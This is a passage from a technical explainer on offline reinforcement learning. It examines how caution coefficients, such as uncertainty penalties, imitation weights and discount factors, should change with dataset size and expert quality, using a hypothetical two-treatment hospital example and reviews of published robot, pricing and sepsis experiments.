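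Many practical methods penalise the squared distance instead. If the action is a dose and the estimated value rises by g for each extra unit, the best departure from the recorded dose is g/(2α). The program then departs from the recorded dose at any α, but the size of the departure still doesn't depend on the number of records.

With either penalty, the practitioner has to lower α by hand. An obvious schedule divides α by the square root of the factor by which the dataset grows. Suppose α starts at 0.5. If the records for both treatments grow 25-fold, α falls to 0.1, and the program switches to B based on data from 100 patients. If only A gains records, the dataset still grows almost 25-fold and α still falls to about 0.1, so the program gives B to everyone based on data from four patients.

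This mistake shows why Buckman and colleagues objected to such schedules. Even a crude uncertainty estimate would help. For example, a schedule based on the number of records for the treatment the program wants to adopt would have left α at 0.5.

### Confidence and the number of comparisons

For one-step decisions, the Hoeffding margins from the previous section, covering k estimates at once, correspond to

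c = √(½ ln(2k/δ)).

The number of records does not appear in this formula, so a larger dataset is not in itself a reason to change c. The permitted chance of failure, δ, and the number of estimates do matter:

| Estimates covered at once | c for δ = 5% | c for δ = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.48 | 2.04 |
| 250 | 2.15 | 2.56 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.96 | 3.27 |

The choice of δ can change the decision. With 10,000 records of A and 100 of B, the program picks B if δ is 5% and A if δ is 0.1%. If B still makes up about 1% of the records as the dataset grows and the averages stay the same, the program switches from A to B once B has 79 records with δ at 5%, or 150 with δ at 0.1%.

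The number of estimates often grows with the dataset. A hospital with more records, for example, can sort its patients into finer groups. Going from two estimates to a million doubles c, so each estimate needs four times as many records to keep its penalty the same. Finer groups also leave fewer records for each estimate. A practitioner who uses new data to add detail may therefore find that the penalties fall little or not at all.

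In some theories the coefficient rises with the data directly. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, analyse problems in which rewards and transitions depend linearly on d features of the state and action. Their coefficient is proportional to

d × √ln(4dN / ((1 − γ)ξ)),

where N is the number of records and ξ is the permitted chance of failure. With 100 features, γ = 0.99 and ξ = 5%, going from a thousand records to a million raises the coefficient by 16%. If the relevant records grow at the same rate, the uncertainty that it multiplies falls by a factor of about 32, so the penalty still falls by a factor of about 27.

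Steier finds a common pattern in guarantees of this kind. The number of records needed is roughly proportional to

coverage ratio × complexity of the problem × ln(1/δ) / ε²,

where ε is the permitted shortfall from the best policy. Tightening δ from 5% to 0.1% multiplies the requirement by only 2.3, whereas coverage that is ten times worse multiplies it by ten. Steier presents this as a way to read the literature and not as a theorem. It agrees with the two-treatment example, where the relevant records mattered more than the total.

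### A Bayesian version

Wang and Zhou (2025), in *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a similar result for a learner that keeps a probability distribution over possible environments. The learner scores a policy by its average value over the worst part of that distribution. The risk level α sets the size of this part, from the whole distribution at α = 0 to the worst 10% at α = 0.9, so a larger α means more caution.

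They show that the score tends to fall below the policy's true value, and they calculate by how much. For a single step and a large dataset, the average underestimate is

γ × φ(z)/(1 − α) × σ/√n.

Here σ is the standard deviation of the next state's value, and n is the number of records in which someone took the policy's action in that state. A standard normal variable falls below z with probability α, and φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at z. The factor φ(z)/(1 − α) acts as the caution coefficient:

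| Risk level α | Implied coefficient | Chance that the score is below the true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 79% |
| 0.9 | 1.75 | 96% |
| 0.99 | 2.67 | 99.6% |

The chances in the last column follow from the theorem and don't depend on n, because more data shrinks the underestimate and the random error in the score at the same rate. This is a good argument for keeping α fixed as the dataset grows. A user who wants to be 96% sure of not overestimating a policy can use the same α with a thousand records as with a million, and the underestimate needed for that assurance shrinks as the records accumulate.

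In problems with many steps, the underestimates add up to as much as 1/(1 − γ) times the largest single one. Raising α from 0.5 to 0.9 makes each underestimate 2.2 times as large, and returning it to its original size takes 4.8 times as many records.

The theorem requires that, in every state, the number of records of the policy's action grow in proportion to the whole dataset. Wang and Zhou point out that this happens when the policy itself collects the data and can reach every state from every other. An offline learner usually evaluates a policy that nobody has followed, so the behaviour policy has to keep trying that policy's actions at a steady rate. If the department has dropped treatment B, the learner's beliefs about B stop changing and the underestimate stops shrinking.

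### The discount factor as a second source of caution

A practitioner can also make a learner more cautious by training it with a lower discount factor than the one used to evaluate the policy. This reduces the weight of the distant future, where estimates depend on the longest chains of uncertain steps. Lowering the discount factor γ from 0.99 to 0.95, for example, shortens the planning horizon, H = 1/(1 − γ), from 100 steps to 20.

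Hu and colleagues derive a limit on regret for a learner that also penalises uncertainty. With rewards of at most 1, the limit is

K × H² + (Hₑ − H),

where Hₑ is the true horizon and H is the one used in training. K is proportional to √(C/N), apart from a slowly changing logarithm, and C measures how poorly the data covers the best policy. Hu and colleagues describe C as the quality of the dataset, but in the terms used here it measures coverage. A shorter horizon reduces the first part, which comes from limited data. It increases the second part, which comes from ignoring later rewards and does not depend on the data at all.

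The sum is smallest at H = 1/(2K), or at Hₑ if that is shorter. The best training horizon is therefore proportional to √(N/C) until it reaches the true horizon. If 20 steps are best for some dataset, 100 steps are best for one 25 times as large with the same coverage. Quadrupling C halves the best horizon. The direction of these changes is more reliable than their size, because the second part of the sum is usually a large overestimate, according to Hu and colleagues.

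A lower discount factor is provably equivalent to a form of pessimism. Training with γ = 0.95 when the true value is 0.99 gives the same policy as keeping 0.99 and assuming that each step has a 4% chance of leading to the worst possible state. If this chance shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, up to a logarithmic factor, the learner has a guarantee without any other penalty. The guarantee applies only once the dataset is large enough to bring the chance below 100%.

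This explains why Hu and colleagues suggest a lower discount factor for datasets that are small or have poor coverage when the learner already has another source of caution, but for large datasets with good coverage when it has none. In both cases, the best discount factor rises toward its true value as data accumulates.

However, the discount factor is an imprecise way to control caution because it applies equally to every action. In the two-treatment example, each decision ends after one step, so the discount factor has no effect and cannot stop a learner from choosing an overrated treatment with only four records.

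#### Evidence on the discount factor

In one experiment, Hu and colleagues trained TD3+BC, which combines value estimates with an imitation penalty, on recordings of simulated robots. They started with 50 recordings of a moderately skilled policy and added fragments of random behaviour. The scores for a two-legged walking robot, on a scale of roughly 0 to 100, were:

| Random fragments added | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.95 |
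|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.0 | 52.2 |
| 10 | 60.9 | 45.7 |
| 50 | 4.3 | 46.8 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 46.6 |

The learner needed more caution even though the dataset had grown. A one-legged hopping robot showed a similar pattern, while a third robot did about equally well with either discount factor. The regret bound does not predict such a collapse because, apart from the logarithm, extra records can only lower the bound. Something outside the theory must be responsible, such as errors in training the neural networks or the imitation penalty pulling the policy toward random actions.

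Another experiment held the number of random fragments at 100 and increased the number of skilled recordings from 0 to 1,000. The best discount factor rose with the number of recordings, as the theory predicts. But the random share of the dataset shrank at the same time, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of size from that of a better mixture. Hu and colleagues also found that the best discount factor is generally higher when the imitation penalty is stronger. The two kinds of caution partly replace each other, so a practitioner who adjusts one after getting more data should also reconsider the other.

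A lower discount factor also helped on large standard datasets when the learner had no imitation penalty. On a task where a robot hand manipulates a pen, the score was 97.1 with γ = 0.95 and 3.6 with γ = 0.99. This is weaker evidence that the discount factor can be the only source of caution, because the learner used an ensemble of 50 value networks, which Hu and colleagues list among the cautious methods.

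### Did the best coefficient fall in experiments?

*Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (2024) makes it possible to check how the best imitation penalty changes with the amount of data. Park, Frans and colleagues trained policies on eight simulated robot tasks, in 15,488 runs, and varied the amount of data used to learn values separately from the amount used to learn the policy. One of their methods, DDPG+BC, maximises the estimated value plus α times the log-probability of the recorded action, so a larger α means more caution.

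They published scores for four values of α at every dataset size. The table shows which α scored highest when the value estimates and the policy used the same amount of data. Of the two value-learning methods, IQL approximates the value of the best recorded actions, while CRL estimates values under the behaviour policy. The scale of α differs between tasks, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

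| Task and value-learning method | 100,000 steps | 300,000 | 1 million | 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking robot, exploratory data (IQL) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Running robot, exploratory data (IQL) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Four-legged robot in a maze (CRL) | 3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Four-legged robot in a maze (IQL) | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Kitchen tasks (IQL) | 100 | 100 | 100 | – |
| Hopping robot (IQL) | 3 | 30 | 30 | – |

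The walking robot needed less caution with more data, as expected. With 100,000 steps, the policy scored 76 at α = 1 and 69 with no penalty. With a million steps, it scored 135 at α = 1 and 250 with no penalty. In the maze, with the same robot and recordings, the best coefficient fell as the dataset grew under CRL but showed no clear trend under IQL. How fast caution should fall therefore depends partly on how the learner estimates values.

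Some entries are based on small differences in score. The maze scores for CRL at 100,000 steps were all 3% or lower, and IQL's dip to 0.3 comes from a score of 60 against 56, a difference within the variation between runs. The rise for the hopping robot is also uncertain, because its best score at 100,000 steps was only 5 points ahead and varied widely. Still, the results don't support a universal rule that the weight on imitation should fall as the dataset grows.

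In the kitchen tasks, the best setting stayed the same with more data, but a wrong setting lowered the score less. Lowering α from 100 to 30 reduced the score from 67 to 26 with 100,000 steps, but only from 99 to 95 with a million. A practitioner with plenty of data may gain little from finding the exact best setting.

The form of the penalty can also impose caution that tuning its coefficient can't remove. Park and colleagues compared DDPG+BC with advantage-weighted regression, which imitates recorded actions but gives more weight to those with better estimated results. On the walking robot with 10 million steps, DDPG+BC scored 425, while the weighted method scored 191 even at its best setting and with the same value estimates. The weighted method does worse partly because it keeps the policy within the range of the recorded actions. In addition, when caution is set low, a few highly rated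 records can dominate training, since a record with a weight of e¹⁰ counts about 3,000 times as much as one with a weight of e².

Park and colleagues also tested what limits a trained policy by letting it continue learning online and comparing its actions with an expert's. In many tasks, its actions improved in the states it reached itself but barely changed in states like those in the dataset, so more data from familiar states would do little good. In the maze, they recorded an expert with different amounts of random noise in its actions, and the noisier data covered a wider range of states. Going from 100,000 to 10 million steps raised the success rate of DDPG+BC from 54% to 65% without noise, and from 38% to 97% with the most noise.

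### Errors that more data leaves in place

In a follow-up, *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) trained four standard methods on datasets of up to a billion steps, about a thousand times the usual size. The four tasks included rearranging eight cubes with a robot arm and steering a humanoid robot through a giant maze. None of the methods solved all four tasks, and all of them failed completely on the eight cubes. Their scores often levelled off far below 100%. On shorter versions of the tasks, such as moving two cubes, the same methods generally improved with more data.

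The likely cause is that errors build up through bootstrapping. To isolate this effect, Park and colleagues built a task like a combination lock, with a long row of states where one action is correct in each and a wrong action sends the learner back to the start. The data covered all states and actions evenly, so relevant records were not scarce. They compared a learner that updates its estimates one step at a time with one that looks 64 steps ahead. Both matched their own training targets about equally well, but the one-step learner's estimates were much further from the true values, and its errors grew with distance from the goal.

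On the robot tasks, looking several steps ahead also improved results substantially in many cases, with the same networks and otherwise the same training objective. Nine other changes, including larger networks and longer training, did not help consistently. The study shows that large errors can remain even with a huge dataset. It does not test whether lowering the weight of the imitation penalty would have helped as the data grew, because none of the nine changes varied that weight.

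A penalty that shrinks with 1/√n accounts only for errors that more data removes, which limits the case for using it. Suppose that doctors in the two-treatment example give B mainly to patients who are already recovering, and that its true average for a typical patient is 0.65 instead of the recorded 0.85. With four records of B, a program with c = 1 chooses A, the better treatment. With 25 times as many records of both treatments, collected in the same way, B's recorded average is still 0.85, but its penalty is only 0.10, and the program switches to B. To prevent this, the practitioner would have to subtract a further amount for suspected bias, which can't be calculated from the number of records.

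## Should caution fall or rise as the data comes from a better expert?

Suppose two hospitals each have 1,000 records of similar patients. At the first, the usual treatment works very well and doctors almost always give it. At the second, the usual treatment is mediocre and doctors often try something else. A program trained on the first hospital's records has less to gain by departing from the doctors' decisions, and it has less evidence about the alternatives, even though the better decisions in those records seem to be a reason for less caution.

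The arguments for less caution and for more caution are both sound, but they apply to different quantities. As the experts improve, the penalty on their own choices tends to shrink, while the margin by which an alternative must beat those choices to be worth adopting tends to grow. The main exception is when the alternatives the experts rarely use are also unusually good.

### The case for less caution

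A good behaviour policy takes good actions often, so an uncertainty-based penalty on those actions is small. The α = 1 guarantee of Buckman and colleagues is therefore strong when a near-optimal policy produced the data.

However, the choice between actions depends on the difference between their penalties, and this argument covers only the penalty on the usual action. Take the score from the previous section, a treatment's average minus c/√n, with c = 1. If the first hospital gave the usual treatment to 990 patients and an alternative to 10, the penalties are 0.03 and 0.32. If the second hospital split its patients 700 to 300, they are 0.04 and 0.06. The usual treatment has a slightly smaller penalty at the first hospital, but the alternative's average must be more than 0.28 higher to be chosen there, compared with 0.02 at the second. The same coefficient therefore favors the usual treatment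 much more strongly at the hospital with the better doctors.

A stronger argument for less caution is that expert doctors seldom experiment at random. When they depart from their usual treatment, they probably choose something sensible. If so, a rare treatment in their records is more likely to work than a rare treatment in a novice's, and a program needs less protection against overrating it.

### The case for more caution

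If the usual treatment saves 90% of patients, an alternative could save at most 10 percentage points more, but up to 90 points fewer. If the usual treatment saves 40%, an alternative could save up to 60 points more or up to 40 points fewer.

The better current practice is, the fewer treatments could improve on it. So when an alternative appears to beat an excellent treatment after a few patients, the result is more likely to be luck than when it appears to beat a poor one. This is the optimizer's curse again, and a better baseline makes it worse.

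Expert records are also often narrow, so they contain little evidence about alternatives to what the expert did. Fully random behaviour only partly solves this. *Offline Reinforcement Learning Hands-On* (2020) points out that random behaviour tries many actions, but only in the states it can reach.

### How much better must an alternative look?

A simple model shows how these arguments fit together. It is an illustration, not a published result, and it covers a single decision.

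Suppose doctors score each patient's recovery. Years of records show that the usual treatment has an average score of v. The true averages of alternative treatments vary around m with variance τ². Doctors have tried one alternative on n patients, whose scores had an average of x, and individual scores vary around a treatment's true average with variance σ². If all these variations follow bell curves, the best estimate of the alternative's true average is

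(nτ²x + σ²m) / (nτ² + σ²).

This estimate lies between the observed average x and the typical alternative m, and it moves toward x as n grows. A program that wants the best expected result should switch when the estimate exceeds v. Rearranging that condition gives

x − v > (σ² / (nτ²)) × (v − m).

The right-hand side is the **switching margin**, the lead the alternative must have in the records. The table uses σ² = 1 and τ² = 0.04. The last two columns give the share of alternatives that are truly better than the usual treatment and the chance that a randomly chosen alternative passes the test.

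| Usual treatment (v) | Typical alternative (m) | Records (n) | Switching margin | Truly better | Chance of switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 10 | 1.00 | 2% | 0.01% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 10 | 0.25 | 31% | 17% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 10 | −0.25 | 69% | 83% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 100 | 0.10 | 2% | 1.3% |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 10 | 0.25 | 31% | 17% |

The first three rows support more caution with better experts. Raising v from 0.6 to 0.9 quadruples the margin. When the usual treatment is worse than the typical alternative, the margin is negative, so the program should switch even if the alternative did slightly worse on its ten patients.

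The last row supports less caution. If the expert's alternatives have a typical average of 0.8 instead of 0.5, the margin falls from 1.00 to 0.25. So the answer depends on the usual treatment's lead over the alternatives, v − m, and not on its quality alone. If experts' alternatives improved as much as their usual treatment, better expertise would leave the margin unchanged.

Good alternatives do not always justify a small margin, because the margin also depends on their variance τ². Suppose the expert considers only treatments of similar quality, so that m is 0.8 but τ² is 0.01 instead of 0.04. The margin then returns to 1.00. Only 16% of these alternatives are truly better than 0.9, and a very high average over ten patients mostly reflects luck.

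In practice, n usually changes along with v. At the first hospital, with v = 0.9, m = 0.5 and 10 records of the alternative, the margin is 1.00. At the second, with v = 0.6 and 300 records, it is about 0.008, or 120 times smaller. The usual treatment's smaller lead accounts for a factor of 4, and the larger number of records for a factor of 30. A researcher who compared only these two hospitals could easily attribute to expertise an effect that comes mostly from coverage.

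In this model, the coefficient, which is the margin measured in standard errors of x, falls as data accumulates. For v = 0.9 and m = 0.5, it drops from 3.2 with 10 records to 1.0 with 100. The previous section's constant coefficient was appropriate for someone who wanted a constant chance of not overestimating a treatment. The rule here maximizes the average result with no aversion to risk, so all its caution comes from prior knowledge of what alternatives are usually like.

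That knowledge is hard to get. A program can estimate v well from expert records, but it may have to guess m and τ² because experts try so few alternatives. The formula also leaves out the selection bias described at the end of the previous section, which can make the correct margin larger.

### Testing an alternative before adopting it

Sonabend-W, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Expert-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Offline Policy Learning and Evaluation*, turn a comparison of this kind into a hypothesis test for problems with many steps. Their program departs from the experts only when the data gives enough evidence that departing is better. It works as follows:

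1. From the records and a prior, the program computes a probability distribution over possible environments. It samples many environments from this distribution and splits them into two halves.
2. It starts at the last decision and works backward. In each state, it finds the best action in every environment of the first half and takes the most frequent winner as its candidate.
3. In the second half, it counts the share of environments in which the candidate is no better than the experts' most common action. This share estimates the probability of the null hypothesis, that departing brings no benefit.
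4. If the share is below a chosen level α, the program adopts the candidate. Otherwise it takes the experts' action.

A smaller α makes this program more cautious. At α = 0 it never departs from the experts, and near α = 1 it adopts almost every candidate. If uncertainty about the candidate's advantage is normally distributed, α converts to an ordinary caution coefficient. At α = 0.5, the candidate only needs a higher expected value. At α = 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01, its expected advantage must be at least 1.28, 1.64 and 2.33 standard deviations, respectively.

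In the illustration, the test with α = 0.05 adds 0.97 to every switching margin when there are ten records, so the margins for usual treatments worth 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 become 0.72, 1.22 and 1.97. With 100 records, it adds only 0.18. The program requires more evidence when the experts are better or the alternatives are rarer, even if the practitioner keeps α fixed.

Sonabend-W and colleagues describe the same behaviour with a medical example. When most physicians follow a good guideline, the program follows it too, because the records contain few alternatives and the estimates for them are very uncertain. The program departs from the majority more often when physicians disagree, because the records then contain more evidence about several treatments. They contrast this with a penalty for departing from the data, which can keep a learner choosing poor actions when the recorded behaviour is a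 noisy version of what the experts intended.

They also prove a limit on regret that has the same form for every α and any quality of behaviour policy. The theorem compares the program with an ideal version that uses the same α but knows the true environment, so it does not show that every α performs equally well. At α = 0, for example, both versions simply copy the experts, so the regret is zero even if the experts are terrible. The paper gives no rule for choosing α, in the main text or the appendix, and says the choice depends on the user's tolerance for risk in the application.

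#### A swimmer in a river

The first experiment uses Riverswim, a test problem with six states in a row. The agent can swim left, which always works, or try to swim right against the current, which often fails. It earns 0.005 for swimming left in the leftmost state and, with probability 0.6, earns 1 for swimming right in the rightmost state. An episode lasts 20 steps, and the best policy earns about 2 per episode on average.

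Sonabend-W and colleagues trained an expert online for 10,000 episodes, then recorded its behaviour while replacing a share ε of its actions with random ones. In the main comparison, they varied ε, kept each dataset at 200 episodes, and ran the program with α = 0.01, 0.05 or 0.1. They tested every policy for 10,000 episodes and repeated the whole process 50 times.

The program performed well across the range of noise levels. When the expert's behaviour was almost deterministic, the smallest α worked well, because the program nearly always imitated the expert. Methods based on deep Q-learning, which trains neural networks to estimate the values of actions, generally lacked enough data to learn a good policy.

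A low α means high caution, so this result favours more caution with near-deterministic expert data. The paper's wording can obscure this because it attributes imitation to rejecting the null hypothesis more often, whereas under the program's own rule, imitation follows from failing to reject it.

The experiment also tests expertise only narrowly. Random actions lowered the average reward in the data, but the expert's intended action remained the most common, and the program falls back on that action. In the terms of the illustration, v stayed the same while n grew. Behaviour cloning did well at every noise level, probably for the same reason. The results therefore cover different amounts of exploration around one good expert and provide little evidence about data from worse experts.

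#### Sepsis records

The second experiment uses 12,991 intensive-care stays of patients with sepsis, each divided into ten four-hour steps. Sonabend-W and colleagues grouped the patients' conditions into 1,000 states and used the same 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses as in the running example. The reward was based on a standard organ-failure score and was higher when there was less organ failure. They trained on 80% of the stays, an average of only about four records per state-action pair.

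Two hand-picked states show how the test works. In a rare state, the estimates for the physicians' treatment and the candidate overlapped almost completely, so the program kept the physicians' treatment. In a common state, physicians had often used both treatments, and the estimates were precise enough for the program to depart from the physicians' treatment at all three levels of α.

Overall, the program hardly departed from the physicians. Several other methods had lower estimated values on the test records, although one that averages random combinations of neural networks did better than the rest. The paper concludes that the data did not support an improvement on the physicians but that a careless method could do substantially worse. These estimates come from models fitted to records, not from treating patients, so they are weaker evidence than the Riverswim scores. They also give no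 reason to prefer one α over another, since the program stayed close to the physicians at all three settings.

### Why adding noise is a poor test of expertise

Many experiments, including the Riverswim experiment and Buckman and colleagues' grid experiment, create worse data by mixing random actions into a good policy. This lowers quality and raises coverage at the same time.

Suppose a hospital has 10,000 records of similar patients and 25 possible treatments. The usual treatment has an average score of 0.9 and the others have a typical average of 0.5. Doctors choose a treatment at random for some share of patients and give the usual treatment to the rest. With the same variances as before, the results are:

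| Share of random choices | Average score in the data | Records per alternative | Switching margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.88 | 20 | 0.50 |
| 30% | 0.78 | 120 | 0.08 |
| 90% | 0.55 | 360 | 0.03 |

The average score and the margin both fall sharply from the first row to the last. The margin shrinks only because the doctors have tried the alternatives more often, and the usual treatment is as good in the last row as in the first. The smaller margin therefore doesn't show that caution should fall as the data gets worse.

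#### A pricing simulation

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* reports a simulation of a shop that has 30 units of a perishable product and 20 periods to sell them. The shop picks one of ten prices in each period, and demand switches between four levels. Each unit left unsold at the end costs $2. The seller whose choices make up the dataset has a preferred price for each level of demand and usually charges that price or one close to it, but picks a price completely at random in a share ε of periods.

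Each learner trained on 500 recorded selling seasons, and the results average 20 repetitions. The table shows the income of the learned policies as a percentage of the best possible:

| Method | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 95–97% | 95–97% | 95–97% |
| Imitation aimed at a high target income | About the same as cloning | About the same as cloning | 86% |
| Conservative Q-learning (CQL) and implicit Q-learning (IQL) | About 92% | About 92% | About 92% |
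| Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) | About 92% | About 92% | 26% |
| Fitted Q-iteration, with no protection | 17–27% | 17–27% | 17–27% |

CQL lowers the estimated values of actions that are rare in the data, and BCQ excludes any action that is too rare compared with the most common one. IQL is the value-learning method from the robot experiments in the previous section.

Cloning did well even when 90% of the prices were random, because the preferred price was still the most common and was close to optimal. As in Riverswim, noise lowered the average quality of the data but not the quality of the action that an imitator would copy. The extra variety was not enough for the learner with no protection to do well. The simulation has 24,800 combinations of state and price but only 10,000 records, so even uniformly random prices would leave most combinations without a record.

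BCQ's failure shows how a method's caution can change while its setting stays the same. BCQ applies its threshold to how often the seller charged each price relative to the others. When the seller charged all prices about equally often, every price passed, and BCQ became much less cautious without enough evidence to justify it. A price can be common relative to the others and still have too few records for a reliable estimate.

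The simulation does not show how the best coefficient changes with expertise. The CQL learner used a coefficient of 0.1, the smallest of four values in a search, and the survey reports no new search for each noise level. The survey treats larger values as a failure because they made the learner take the recorded seller's action in most states. But cloning the same seller earned about four points more than CQL did, so larger values should have raised the score if they had reproduced the preferred prices faithfully. The search is therefore weak evidence about how much caution suited the data.

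A second example in the survey shows that bad data does not always justify less caution. An operator chooses whether to keep or replace an engine, and the best policy is to keep it at low mileage and replace it at high mileage. The recorded operator mostly replaced engines at low mileage. The dataset has no records of replacing at high mileage and 40 records of each other combination. At high mileage, the true value of replacing the engine is 4.31, against 4.08 for keeping it. A learner with no penalty estimated these values at 0 and 2.0 respectively, and CQL estimated them at −2.8 and 2.0, so both would keep the engine. Removing the penalty did not correct the mistake because the data held no evidence about the better action.

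### Measuring quality and coverage separately

*Understanding the Effects of Dataset Characteristics on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Schweighofer, Hofmarcher and colleagues, 2021) avoids part of this problem by scoring each dataset on both trajectory quality (the average total reward of its episodes) and state-action coverage (the number of different state-action pairs it contains). The longer version of the study, *A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), describes 150 datasets with different combinations of the two scores. The study trained every learning method on every dataset, and all the tasks had a limited set of actions.

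The methods fell into three groups:

- Behaviour cloning improved as quality rose.
- Variants of the deep Q-network (DQN), which have no penalty for leaving the data, needed high coverage.
- Methods that keep the learned policy close to the data did well if quality or coverage was high, or if both were moderate.

On high-quality data, cloning matched or beat the best offline learning methods. Cloning is the most cautious approach and the DQN variants the least, so the results suggest that caution helps more when data quality is higher and is less necessary when coverage is better. Less caution would then suit expert data only if the data also covered the alternatives well. This is an inference from comparing methods, since the study did not vary the coefficient within one method.

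The coverage score is also cruder than the ratio from earlier sections. It counts each state-action pair in the data once, no matter how often the pair appears, and it weights useful and useless actions equally. Two datasets with equal scores can therefore differ greatly in the number of records per alternative, and the switching margin depends on that number.

*The Impact of Data Distribution on Q-learning with Function Approximation* (2021) tests coverage more directly. As the behaviour policy became more random, a DQN's performance first improved and then declined, which fits a trade-off between coverage and quality. Ensuring broad coverage separately from the choice of behaviour policy substantially improved the DQN in all environments, but did not substantially improve CQL. The paper attributes the difference to CQL's penalty, which stops errors about rare actions from spreading to the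 values of neighbouring states. Caution and coverage are partly substitutes, so a penalty is more useful when expert data is narrow.

Coverage can matter more than quality, but how much more depends on the problem. *Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games* (2024) studies games with very large numbers of players. It finds that coverage correlates strongly with performance, while quality is a weaker predictor except when the data is expert or fully random. Those extremes matter most for a claim about experts. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) finds that coverage governs performance in scheduling, where a learner can do well even when trained on random solutions. The paper attributes this to two features of the problem: the reward at each step matches the final objective exactly, and every complete schedule takes the same number of steps. Few medical problems have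 either feature.

#### Changing the expert but not the data

Another way to separate the two effects is to keep the dataset fixed and change the policy that the learner is penalized for departing from. Hu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Iteratively Refined Behavior Regularization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, did this on four datasets from simulated walking and hopping robots. From each dataset they took the best 5% of episodes, the middle 5% and the worst 5%, and cloned a reference policy from each group. They trained the same value-based learner with each of these references in the penalty.

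The learner that stayed close to the best reference outperformed the one that stayed close to the worst on all four datasets. The trained policy was always at least about as good as its reference. The experiment did not vary the penalty's weight, so it does not show which weight is best, but it shows that the same kind of caution hurts performance much less when the reference is good.

For example, suppose the ideal dose of a drug is 10, and the harm from any other dose is the square of its distance from 10. With the squared-distance penalty from the previous section and α = 1, the program picks the dose halfway between the recorded one and the ideal one. If experts recorded a dose of 9, the program gives 9.5 and the harm is 0.25. If novices recorded a dose of 4, it gives 7 and the harm is 9, or 36 times as much. A practitioner can therefore use a strong behaviour penalty with expert data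 but not with novice data, even when the program's estimate of the ideal dose is exact.

#### Mixed levels of expertise

A dataset with a medium average score might come from one mediocre operator or from a mixture of excellent and terrible ones. In the mixture, a program that could tell good decisions from bad would have an excellent policy to follow, but a penalty for departing from the dataset as a whole would also pull it toward the bad decisions.

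In *General Flexible f-divergence for Challenging Offline RL Datasets*, Wang, Forbes and colleagues (2026) built datasets of this kind from two, four or ten policies with different levels of skill, and made each policy's actions deterministic. They found that common measures of reward and coverage overlapped so much between types of dataset that a practitioner could not reliably use them to identify the type of a single dataset. They argue that different levels of skill and randomness require different constraints.

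Their results also show that the same data can suit one learner and not another. On a hopping robot, IQL's score fell from 101 with data from two policies to 64 with data from ten. The score of OptiDICE, which penalises differences between how often the learned policy and the data visit each state-action pair, rose from 45 to 90. A practitioner who knows only the average skill of the recorded operators therefore has little basis for setting a coefficient.

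### The settings researchers actually chose

Published settings offer a more direct look at how the best coefficient varies with the data. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Conservative State Value Estimation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, list a separate setting for different types of dataset. Their method has two sources of caution. One lowers the estimated values of states outside the data. The other is advantage-weighted regression, the weighted form of imitation from the previous section, which here gives each recorded action a weight of

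exp(β × advantage),

where the advantage is how much better the action is than the policy's average action in that state. At β = 0, all recorded actions have the same weight and the method clones the data. A larger β concentrates on the actions with the best estimates. So a **smaller** β is more cautious, and 1/β plays the role of the caution coefficient.

The datasets come from D4RL, a standard collection of recordings of simulated robots. "Medium" data comes from a partly trained policy. "Medium-replay" contains everything recorded while that policy was being trained, including its early failures, and "medium-expert" combines medium and expert data. For the robot hand, "human" data comes from a few human demonstrations, and "cloned" data adds recordings of a policy trained to imitate them.

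| Robot | Type of data | β | 1/β | Effect of one extra unit of advantage on a record's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking, hopping and running | Random, medium | 3 | 0.33 | 20 times as much |
| Walking, hopping and running | Medium-replay, medium-expert, expert | 0.1 | 10 | 1.1 times as much |
| Hand | Human, cloned | 30 | 0.03 | About 10 trillion times as much |
| Hand | Expert | 0.01 | 100 | 1.01 times as much |

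The expert datasets have the most cautious settings. The coefficient 1/β is 30 times as large for expert data as for random data on the first group of robots, and 3,000 times as large for expert data as for human data on the hand. A smaller β means more caution, so the fall in β from 3 for random data to 0.1 for expert data supports more caution with experts.

For the other source of caution, Chen and colleagues list the same settings for every dataset, a starting penalty of 10 and a budget of 10. During training, the penalty rises when the values of states outside the data exceed those of recorded states by more than the budget, and falls otherwise. Only the weight on imitation depended on the type of data, so even within this one method, whether the caution setting changed depends on which setting is meant.

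These choices do not vary consistently with data quality. Medium-replay data has a lower average quality than medium data and covers more situations, which are both reasons for less caution, but Chen and colleagues gave it a coefficient 30 times as large. The human demonstrations are narrow and come from people who could do the task, yet they received the least cautious setting.

Differences in scale could explain part of the pattern. The advantage is measured in units of reward, so it can be larger in a dataset with larger rewards or a wider mix of good and bad outcomes. If typical advantages are 30 times as large in one dataset as in another, reducing β from 3 to 0.1 leaves the typical weights unchanged. The nominal caution coefficient, 1/β, rises 30-fold, but the actual preference for imitation stays the same. Separating this effect from a real need for more caution requires the distribution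 of advantages in each dataset as well as the published values.

The settings were also chosen from only a few values, based on how the resulting policies scored in the simulator, and a hospital could not test policies this way. The chosen settings are evidence against a general rule that expert data needs a smaller coefficient, but they are too coarse to show how quickly the coefficient should rise.

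## When does a cautious learner become an imitator?

With a large enough caution coefficient, a learner's choices stop depending on outcomes. The score from earlier sections is a treatment's average minus c/√n. As c grows, differences between the averages matter less, until the treatment with the most records always scores highest. The program then chooses the treatment the doctors used most often. Similarly, with the proximal penalty, the learner reproduces the recorded behaviour exactly once the coefficient exceeds a certain value.

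The same thing happens in TD3+BC, the method with an imitation penalty from the experiments on discount factors. As *Expert or not?* (2025) writes it, the learner maximises

λ × estimated value − (chosen action − recorded action)².

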